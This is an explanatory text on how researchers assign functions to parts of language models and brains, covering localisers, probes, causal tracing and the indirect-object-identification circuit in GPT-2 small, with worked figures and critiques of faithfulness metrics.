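In the "Keys beside it" example, the other two scores are 0, so a weight of 0.99 requires raising the score from 3 to log(99 × 2), or about 5.3.

Maka and colleagues use this to separate three things people might mean by saying a head's function is to link a pronoun to its noun. The head may attend from one to the other. The model may rely on this attention, in which case forcing the attention weight down to 0.01 will reduce accuracy. Or more attention may help, in which case forcing the weight up to 0.99 will increase accuracy.

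A head's attention map often doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that head. Head 14-9 of EuroLLM 1.7B attends strongly to the English pronoun when the model is about to write the German one. Yet when Maka and colleagues set this attention weight to values between 0.01 and 0.99, none changed the model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They suspect that other heads supply the same information. If so, the map correctly shows what this head does, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the translation depends on the head.

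The study covered 50 combinations of model, target language and type of ambiguity. It used gradients to pick out the most promising pairs of heads and positions, which reduced the computation by more than 96%. Some heads improved translations when they attended to any of several things. Heads 18-6 and 18-14 of EuroLLM 1.7B did so across target languages and types of ambiguity, including pronouns and verbs that English leaves out. The results for polite forms of address and word endings were not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how general these heads are.

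Maka and colleagues also trained some heads to attend more to the useful positions, changing only their query and key weights. Before training, EuroLLM 1.7B chose the right German pronoun 83.1% of the time. For head 19-4, forcing the attention had raised this by 2.8 percentage points, and training raised it by 2.7. For head 21-15, forcing had added 3.6 points, but training added only 1.0.

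## Assigning functions to whole layers and brain areas

Claims about brain areas and layers tend to be broad, such as "this area handles language" or "the middle layers store facts". Parts this large could easily do several jobs, so researchers have to show both that a part does the job in question and that it does little else.

### Finding the same area in different brains

An area that responds to faces sits in a slightly different place in each person's brain, so averaging many people's scans point by point mixes its responses with those of neighbouring areas. A functional localiser avoids this by finding the area separately in each person. The researcher presents two kinds of stimuli that differ mainly in the property of interest, picks out the points that respond more to one kind, and measures how those points respond in new data.

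The new data matter because points chosen for their large differences will show a difference in the data used to choose them, even if it is only noise. Suppose none of 100,000 points responds differently to faces, so any measured differences are noise. The 1,000 points with the largest measured differences in favor of faces will still show an average difference of about 2.7 standard errors. In a second scan, the average difference for those same points will be about zero.

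Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was more active for faces than for common objects in 12 of 15 people. They then ran new tests on the area they had located in each person. It responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. These results make it less likely that the area responds to complex shapes or body parts in general.

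Which brain area appears to be specific to faces depends on what the faces are compared with. In McCarthy, Puce and colleagues' *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus* (1997), faces shown among meaningless patterns activated regions on both sides of the brain, and so did flowers. When shown among ordinary objects, faces activated only a small region on the right, and flowers activated nothing. A researcher who compared faces only with meaningless patterns would have drawn the "face area" much too large.

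Electrode studies provide evidence that the area matters for behaviour. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from 24 patients and found small sites that responded to faces but not to cars or butterflies. Electrical stimulation of the same region often left patients briefly unable to name familiar faces. A later case suggests that stimulation can disrupt how patients see faces, not just their recall of names. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a patient's fusiform gyrus, and the patient saw the doctor's face change shape while other objects in the room hardly changed.

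In their review *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) argue that face perception has its own network, which few if any other abilities share. The main challenge to this view came from James Haxby and colleagues, who reported in 2001 that they could tell from patterns of brain activity whether a person was looking at a face, even after excluding the points that responded most to faces. So other areas hold information about faces, but the brain may not use those areas to recognise faces.

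### The language network

The usual localiser for language compares brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "bizby" and "acworrily". *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reports that it picks out five core areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas respond at least twice as strongly to sentences as to music, arithmetic, faces or any other non-linguistic task tested. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, and comparing normal speech with speech played backwards finds much the same areas.

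An area can pass the localiser test without belonging to the network. Part of the angular gyrus, further back in the brain, also responds more to sentences than to non-words, and researchers originally included it. But it responds strongly to meaningful things other than language, and its response doesn't depend on how complex a sentence's grammar is. Its activity is also less closely correlated with that of the other areas, so Fedorenko and colleagues no longer count it as part of the network.

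They also warn against anatomical labels such as "Broca's area", because any region large enough to have such a name includes several areas with different functions. That may be one reason activity in Broca's area was such weak evidence of language in Poldrack's calculation.

### Losing grammar but keeping arithmetic

Researchers can test whether other abilities depend on the language areas by studying people with brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who all had large injuries on the left side of the brain. To test their grammar, the researchers had them match pictures to sentences in which only the word order showed who did what, such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". Some arithmetic problems also depend on order, such as 59 − 13 and 13 −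 59.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2) (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The three men's bracket scores are less impressive than their other scores, but only seven of their combined errors came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. In the example, that mistake gives 24 instead of 6.

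These results show that people can calculate without being able to understand such sentences, but not that grammar and arithmetic use separate machinery. Varley and colleagues point out that both might rely on one system for handling structure, which after the injury can still be used for numbers but not for words. S.O. also had some grammar left, since he correctly judged whether written sentences were grammatical in 35 of 40 cases. He had been a university professor with advanced skill in mathematics, so his arithmetic may have been unusually robust.

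In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described a patient with the opposite pattern. C.G. could not deal with numbers above four, but her language was largely intact. Her case and those of the three men together form a double dissociation.

Language and arithmetic seem less separate in other patients. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but was severely impaired at multiplication and division, perhaps because people learn multiplication tables as strings of words. That explanation fits Varley's patients poorly, because all three could multiply by 13, 15 and 18, which few people learn by heart. About 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, according to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, and studies have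 reached different conclusions about how far this trouble and aphasia depend on the same brain regions. A stroke can damage two neighbouring regions at once, so finding both problems in one patient is weak evidence that they depend on the same region.

Fedorenko and colleagues report that people whose brain damage is mostly confined to the language areas can still reason and work out what other people are thinking. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network somewhat in healthy people, but people with severe aphasia do it normally, so the task doesn't require that activity.

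### Areas that serve many tasks

Some brain areas are involved in many kinds of task. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whether they involve arithmetic, logic, computer code or remembering positions on a grid. A researcher who tested it only with arithmetic might wrongly conclude that it is specialized for arithmetic.

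Such areas may be common. Michael Anderson compared 1,469 imaging experiments in 2010 and found that a typical region of cortex was active in nearly nine of eleven kinds of task. But his regions were large and defined by anatomy, and his data were averaged across brains, which mixes neighbouring areas together. The language areas look specialised partly because researchers located them separately in each person. Although the language network has a clear outer boundary, Fedorenko's team finds no division of labour between grammar and word meaning within it, since every language area responds to both.

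### The localiser in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all twelve items long, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream at the end of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such units. They ranked the units by the statistic

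t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation for the two kinds of text. If the means are 1.2 and 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1, t is about 4.4.

In ten models, they then switched off the highest-ranked units and tested the model's grammar and language comprehension. Switching off the top 0.125% of units, or about 164 in that Llama model, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With the top 1% switched off, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". When a random 1% was switched off instead, it still finished the sentence correctly.

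Random units are a weak comparison because the selected units might include the coordinate that the super weight writes to, or others like it. Switching those off would produce gibberish whether or not they had anything to do with language. A better comparison would use random units whose activations are about as large as those of the selected units.

Removing a model's language units also doesn't resemble aphasia. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without these units can't do any task presented in words, which includes every task it is given. Varley's patients could read "59 − 13" in digits and solve it. So the experiment shows that models need these units, but it can't show that reasoning survives without them.

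The team also tried localisers for other networks. They compared hard arithmetic to easy arithmetic to find units for demanding problems. They then compared stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs to find units for social reasoning. Switching off the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for beliefs.

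A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), had even less success. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It added a comparison with the units least active during the task, and removing those sometimes reduced performance more than removing the selected units. Removing units selected by the mathematics localiser often impaired social reasoning more than removing those selected by the social localiser.

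### Different neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues got much clearer results with a different method in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They used attribution patching to choose MLP neurons that affect the answer, instead of units that respond more to one kind of text. They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

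The 46 tasks fell into four groups, each meant to match a network in the human brain. The language tasks included subject-verb agreement and plurals of invented words. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and code. The physical reasoning tasks included questions about whether things float or melt, and the social reasoning tasks included questions about emotions and beliefs. Each problem was paired with a similar one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

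For each task, the team took the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared two tasks using the Jaccard index:

overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on either list

The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups. With lists of 2,000 neurons, tasks in the same group shared about 460 neurons and tasks in different groups about 120. Two random lists would share only about two, so tasks in different groups use "different neurons" only in a relative sense. A clustering program that sorted the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four groups.

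Then, while the model did one task, the researchers set another task's neurons to the values they would have had on the twin problem.

| Source of the neurons | Number of tasks | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the group | Loss of accuracy in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

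The overall averages were 25.9% within groups and 2.5% between them. But about two thirds of the pairs within groups come from formal reasoning, and many of those are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the within-group average to about 19%. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns wasn't statistically significant.

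The size of the losses also depends on the intervention. A value from the twin problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the neurons' activity with its average instead reduced the loss within the language group from 19.6% to 6.2%, and within physical reasoning from 14.9% to 1.8%. The effects within groups were still larger than those between groups.

Han and colleagues checked whether the tasks in each group merely share vocabulary. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others, and found only a division between language and everything else. Sorting the tasks by prompt similarity also recovered the four groups less well than sorting them by neurons did (0.39 at best, against 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match).

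These checks compare the prompts but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks and some code tasks end in a number, and the social tasks often end in a feeling or a judgement. Since the team measured each neuron at the last position before the answer, some of the shared neurons may just make numbers or emotion words more likely. Testing tasks that need the same reasoning but different kinds of answer would help show whether the neurons are involved in the reasoning or only in producing a certain kind of answer.

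Switching off language neurons hardly affected reasoning in Han's experiment, but it destroyed every ability tested in AlKhamissi's. The two teams use "language" to mean different things. Han's neurons help the model choose between forms such as "is" and "are", while AlKhamissi's units respond to sentences in general, so without them the model can't process the question.

Neurons for all four groups were mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early layers. If that is right, "the reasoning layers" contain several sets of neurons with different jobs, and no layer is dedicated to just one kind of reasoning.

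### Giving functions to layers

The oldest way to find out what a layer does is to train probes at different depths. Ian Tenney and colleagues did this in 2019 with a 24-layer version of BERT. For each task, they gave a probe access to the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) from adding layer ℓ. They summarised the results as

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

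If adding layer 1 raises a probe's score by 6 points, layer 2 by 3 and layer 3 by 1, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. The expected layer was 3.4 for identifying parts of speech and 9.5 for working out what a pronoun refers to, which suggested that BERT handles simple grammar first. A second measure, based on how much weight a probe gives each layer when it can use all of them, put the same tasks at 11.7 and 15.8. The two measures agreed on the order but differed by six to eight layers on the positions, so we can't tell from such figures which layer performs a task.

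Another way is to read the model's prediction from its intermediate layers. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist did this with a method called the logit lens, which multiplied the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, normally applied only to the final vector. Suppose the matrix's rows for "are" and "is" are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). If the stream is (0, 1, 0) at layer 10, the scores are 0 and 1, so the lens predicts "is". If the stream is (2, 1, 0) by layer 20, the scores are 2 and −1, so the lens now predicts "are", which means something between those layers favoured the plural.

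The logit lens often produces nonsense when applied to early layers, perhaps because they hold information in a form that only later layers can use. Nora Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Its output makes more sense, but as with any trained probe, some of it may come from the probe's training rather than from the layer.

Removing or moving layers tests whether the model needs them. In 2024, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several families of models. Without retraining, the models still made 72–95% of their original predictions, except when the change involved the first or last layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark combined these results with probes and lens readings to propose four stages.

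| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Combine pieces of words into words and phrases | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Early to middle | Build up features of the text | Probes improve, but the lens makes little progress towards the next token |
| Middle to late | Turn features into predictions | More neurons promote particular tokens, and the lens approaches the final answer |
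| Last layers | Sharpen the prediction | More neurons suppress tokens |

All this evidence changes gradually with depth, so the stages describe tendencies and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of choice.

Qi Sun and colleagues tried more drastic changes on Llama 2 in the same year. Running the middle layers in a random order or in parallel reduced performance gradually. Replacing them all with copies of a single middle layer reduced it much more, so the layers are not interchangeable even though they tolerate reordering. Reordering affected mathematics more than most other tasks, probably because later steps in a calculation depend on the results of earlier ones.

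### Why the boundaries are soft

A transformer can tolerate such treatment because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose the stream is a single number, 10, and one layer adds 2 while the next adds a tenth of whatever it receives. The stream goes from 10 to 12 to 13.2 in the normal order, and from 10 to 11 to 13 in the reverse order. The swap changes the result by only 0.2 because what the second layer adds depends only slightly on the first.

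Deleting the first of these layers gives 11, so everything else in the stream remains. In a network without residual connections, the next layer would receive input unlike any it received in training. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues found that removing almost any one layer from a residual image classifier barely affected its accuracy, whereas removing one from an older kind of classifier without residual connections reduced it to guessing.

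Since a layer can also use the output of much earlier layers, a function may be spread over distant layers, and neighbouring layers may be largely unrelated. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts found in 2025 that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contributed much less to the stream than those in the first half. Their comparison of small and large models suggested that larger ones spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If so, a function found in layer 12 of one model might take up layers 20 to 25 in a larger one.

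### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on factual recall shows that convincing evidence for where a function is located can fail to support the obvious conclusion. Kevin Meng and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, help it continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their 2022 method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. In the altered run, they kept the prompt the same but added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. They then restored the normal activity at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

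Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. To separate the effects of MLP and attention blocks, Meng and colleagues restored each type's outputs in about ten neighbouring layers at once. At the same token, restoring the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs brought back only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject.

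They then built ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix in that region to make the model say, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked every time on the original prompt and 96% of the time on paraphrases, which seemed to confirm that they had found the right region.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing has the largest effect for that fact, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They traced facts in GPT-J and edited them at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

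The team considered whether ordinary editing was the wrong test, since inserting a false fact isn't the reverse of restoring a true one. They tried other kinds of edit, including one that made the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is very close to what tracing does. For every kind of edit, the tracing results improved the predictions by at most about three percentage points.

The residual stream may explain why editing one layer can change a fact stored in another. Each layer adds its output to this stream, so a strong enough edit at layer 5 can override a fact that the model normally retrieves at layer 10. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can insert a new fact, but doesn't show that the layer stored the old one.

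The tracing may also have exaggerated the role of the middle layers. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that adding noise to the subject gave a clearer peak in those layers than replacing it with another subject. They also found that restoring several layers together gave a larger peak than the layers' separate effects would suggest.

Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers gave the MLP layers the wrong role because nobody had worked out step by step how the model produces the answer. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed a sequence of steps in which early MLP layers add many facts about the subject at its last token, information from the words that specify the question passes to the end of the prompt, and later attention heads pick out the requested fact. In their account, retrieving the fact takes several parts of the model at different depths, so the question of where it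 is stored has no single answer.

In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues used this kind of account to choose which layers to edit when removing facts from a model. They changed only the MLP layers that they found add the relevant fact to the subject's representation. These edits remained more effective than edits at layers chosen by causal tracing when the model was asked about the facts in a different format, and they made the removed facts harder for the model to relearn.

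## Matching parts to the steps of an algorithm

Guo's team could choose which layers to edit because other researchers had already worked out, step by step, how a model recalls a fact. To claim that an attention head performs one step of an algorithm, a researcher has to specify the step's input and output, then show that the head's input and output match them.

### Writing down the steps first

At least three simple algorithms can correctly complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model could drop every name that occurs twice and give the one that remains. It could find the subject of the last clause and give the other name. Or it could give the name that appears first in the sentence. Before examining the model's internals, a researcher can look for sentences where the algorithms give different answers.

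| Order of names | Drop repeated names | Avoid the last subject | Give the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | Mary | John |
| John, Mary, Mary, John | No name remains | Mary | John |

GPT-2 small does well whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, so it can't just be giving the first name.

Working out where each step could happen also helps. A head in this model can only attend to the current token and earlier ones, so the second "John" is the first position where the model can detect a repeat. The answer has to be available at the last token, "to". A model that drops repeated names therefore needs parts like these.

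| Step | Position | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeat | Second "John" | The current name and earlier ones | A signal that "John" occurs twice |
| Exclude the repeated name | "to" | That signal | Something that keeps "John" from being chosen |
| Give the remaining name | "to" | The earlier names and the exclusion | A higher score for "Mary" |

The researcher then looks for the parts, usually starting with those that affect the answer directly, then finding the parts that those depend on, and so on back to the input. A part matches a step if it takes in and produces what the table predicts for that step. The researcher also needs to record whatever doesn't fit, such as steps that no part seems to perform and parts that affect the answer without performing any step.

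Matching parts to steps is messier than it looks in published papers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually guess and test several times but present only the final description. Readers rarely learn how many algorithms the researchers rejected before finding one that fitted.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

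In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) matched the algorithm that drops repeated names to GPT-2 small's attention heads. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For comparison, they used sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

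Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
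| Name mover | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names from "to", and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute more to the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues started from the model's answer and used path patching to find three heads that directly raised the logit difference. They called these heads name movers. On average, 59% of the heads' attention was on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score (a correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads would copy any name, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

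Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something has to direct their attention to "Mary". The researchers used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) in the middle of the model. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be sending the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To find out which, Wang's team patched in the heads' output from sentences that changed only the name, only the position, or both. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

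| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name signal alone lowers it by 1.78. The algorithm therefore relies more on marking a place in the sentence to ignore than on dropping the name "John". The position signal probably gives the distance between the two "Johns", because adding words at the start of the sentence had almost no effect.

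S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they have to get its position from other heads. Tracing the inputs to their values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, both active at the second "John". Patching these heads' outputs to carry a false position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads normally raise the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, but here the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John". Testing them only on random repeated text would not have revealed this role.

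### What the three steps leave out

The negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer, have no role in the algorithm. Wang's team guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident. The later work on copy suppression supports this, since one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, became the standard example of a copy-suppression head.

The algorithm doesn't predict the backup name movers either, which compensate so well that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the backup behaviour, but McGrath's later result makes this less likely.

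The account also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so together they do something essential that nobody had described.

The algorithm predicts one kind of failure. If an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" repeats the other name, no unrepeated name remains. GPT-2 small then wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened 0.4% of the time, so the longer text wasn't the cause. But the model was still right about 77% of the time. A model that relied only on repetition should do little better than guessing here, so GPT-2 small must also use some other information.

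### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on three criteria. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when the heads in X work normally and every other head's output is set to its average over the three-name sentences. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, K any set of heads in C, and C∖K the circuit without K.

For faithfulness, the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so this should be small:

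|F(M) − F(C)|

For completeness, the two should also match after the same heads are removed from both, so this should be small for every K:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

For minimality, every head v should make a difference in some situation, so this should be large for at least one K that doesn't include v:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which is why people often describe the circuit as 87% faithful.

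Completeness matters because a circuit can be faithful and still miss half the mechanism. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough, a circuit that includes only one does as well as the model. But removing that route from both makes the circuit fail, while the model still succeeds through the other route.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang's team had to sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang's team acknowledged that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test. The sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could tell from them what the circuit was missing.

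Head 10 in layer 8 is one of four S-inhibition heads. With the other three removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01, and removing this head as well lowers it to 0.24. Its minimality score is therefore 0.77, or 22% of the model's logit difference. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%, which is a low threshold. Because the score ignores the sign of the change, a head also passes if removing it raises the logit difference. This happened with one of the name movers, whose removal raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when the other two were already removed.

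A simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. But tests on random sets of heads and on whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. A researcher who had looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the less complete circuit.

Later papers usually express the first two criteria as fractions, as the study of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B did:

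faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

completeness = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the result with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. This version of completeness tests only one set K, the whole circuit, so it's much easier to pass than Wang's. Like the benchmark's CPR score, faithfulness can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48.

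### The same circuit with different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested Wang's circuit with different methods.

Wang's team had described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran a test closest to the original claim, ablating only the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The median faithfulness in this test was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token position. Scores also fell, at least when they ablated whole heads, if they replaced activity with its value on one three-name sentence instead of an average over many. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that name John first than on sentences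 that name Mary first.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit is 100% faithful. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang's team averaged first, which gave lower scores than the other method.

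An average can also hide poor matches. The circuit in that example does the task about as well as the model on average, but often not on individual sentences. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices change the task. The three-name sentences all call for a name at the end, so average activity over them still carries the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose the right one. Setting activity to zero removes that information, so the circuit also has to work out that a name is needed. Neither method is wrong, but a score means little unless the paper also reports which kind of ablation it used.

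The choice of metric also limits the account. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was right on this task 79.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang's study. The most likely reason is that Wang's measure, the logit difference, compares only the two names, so "Mary" can count as right even when a third word scores higher. This could easily happen, since the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. A circuit found with the logit difference may not explain such errors.

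### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Researchers have since matched neurons to steps in larger models. A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If it uses two steps, parts representing Texas should be active, although the question doesn't mention Texas, and changing those parts should change which capital the model gives.

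In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to study this question. They reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely takes several such steps internally. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the analysis with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about Dallas, the researchers used their gradient method, RelP, to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. They then picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

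| Group | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | One mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | One for the word in English, one for several languages |
| Capital | 6 | One for Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | One for words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. This fits the two-step algorithm, because the step that gives a capital still works but no longer receives the right state. Changing the other groups also had the expected effects, except for the "state" group, which never changed the top answer, so the only evidence for its role is its descriptions.

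The team also tested one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions about different cities. Scaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. We would expect this if the neuron helps with the step from state to capital, since a model that fails at that step has only the state to give as an answer.

The evidence for the groups is weaker than the matching results suggest. The researchers knew the categories from the Claude study before they sorted the neurons, and they chose the neurons partly for their descriptions. The other 234 neurons have no assigned role. The team had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, regardless of the task. Like the agreement circuit, this one leaves out the attention heads. The experiments also don't rule out a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two steps.

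In their later work on describing circuits automatically, Arora and colleagues replaced the hand sorting with a program. It compares neurons by which earlier tokens drive them and which answers they promote, and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The program is therefore unlikely to group neurons that respond to the same words but push towards different answers. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs it grouped had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14–20% for standard clustering methods. People still have to choose the number of groups, but they no longer have to decide in advance what the groups should represent.

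### Motion detection in the fly

The best-known case of matching brain cells to an algorithm began in the 1950s, when Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt studied how insects detect the direction of motion. A single light receptor can't do this, because it registers only changes in brightness at one point. Hassenstein and Reichardt held a beetle in place while it gripped a lightweight straw globe with forking paths, which turned under its feet as it walked. The beetle tended to turn with a moving pattern, so its choices at the forks showed which direction of motion it had detected.

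In 1956 they proposed an algorithm that correlates the signals from two neighbouring points after delaying one of them:

R(t) = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

Here A and B are the changes in brightness at the left and right points, and τ is the delay. Suppose a bright spot takes 50 milliseconds to move from left to right, and τ is also 50 milliseconds. The delayed signal from the left then arrives just as the spot reaches the right point. The first product is 1, the second is 0, and R is 1. If the spot moves from right to left, R is −1.

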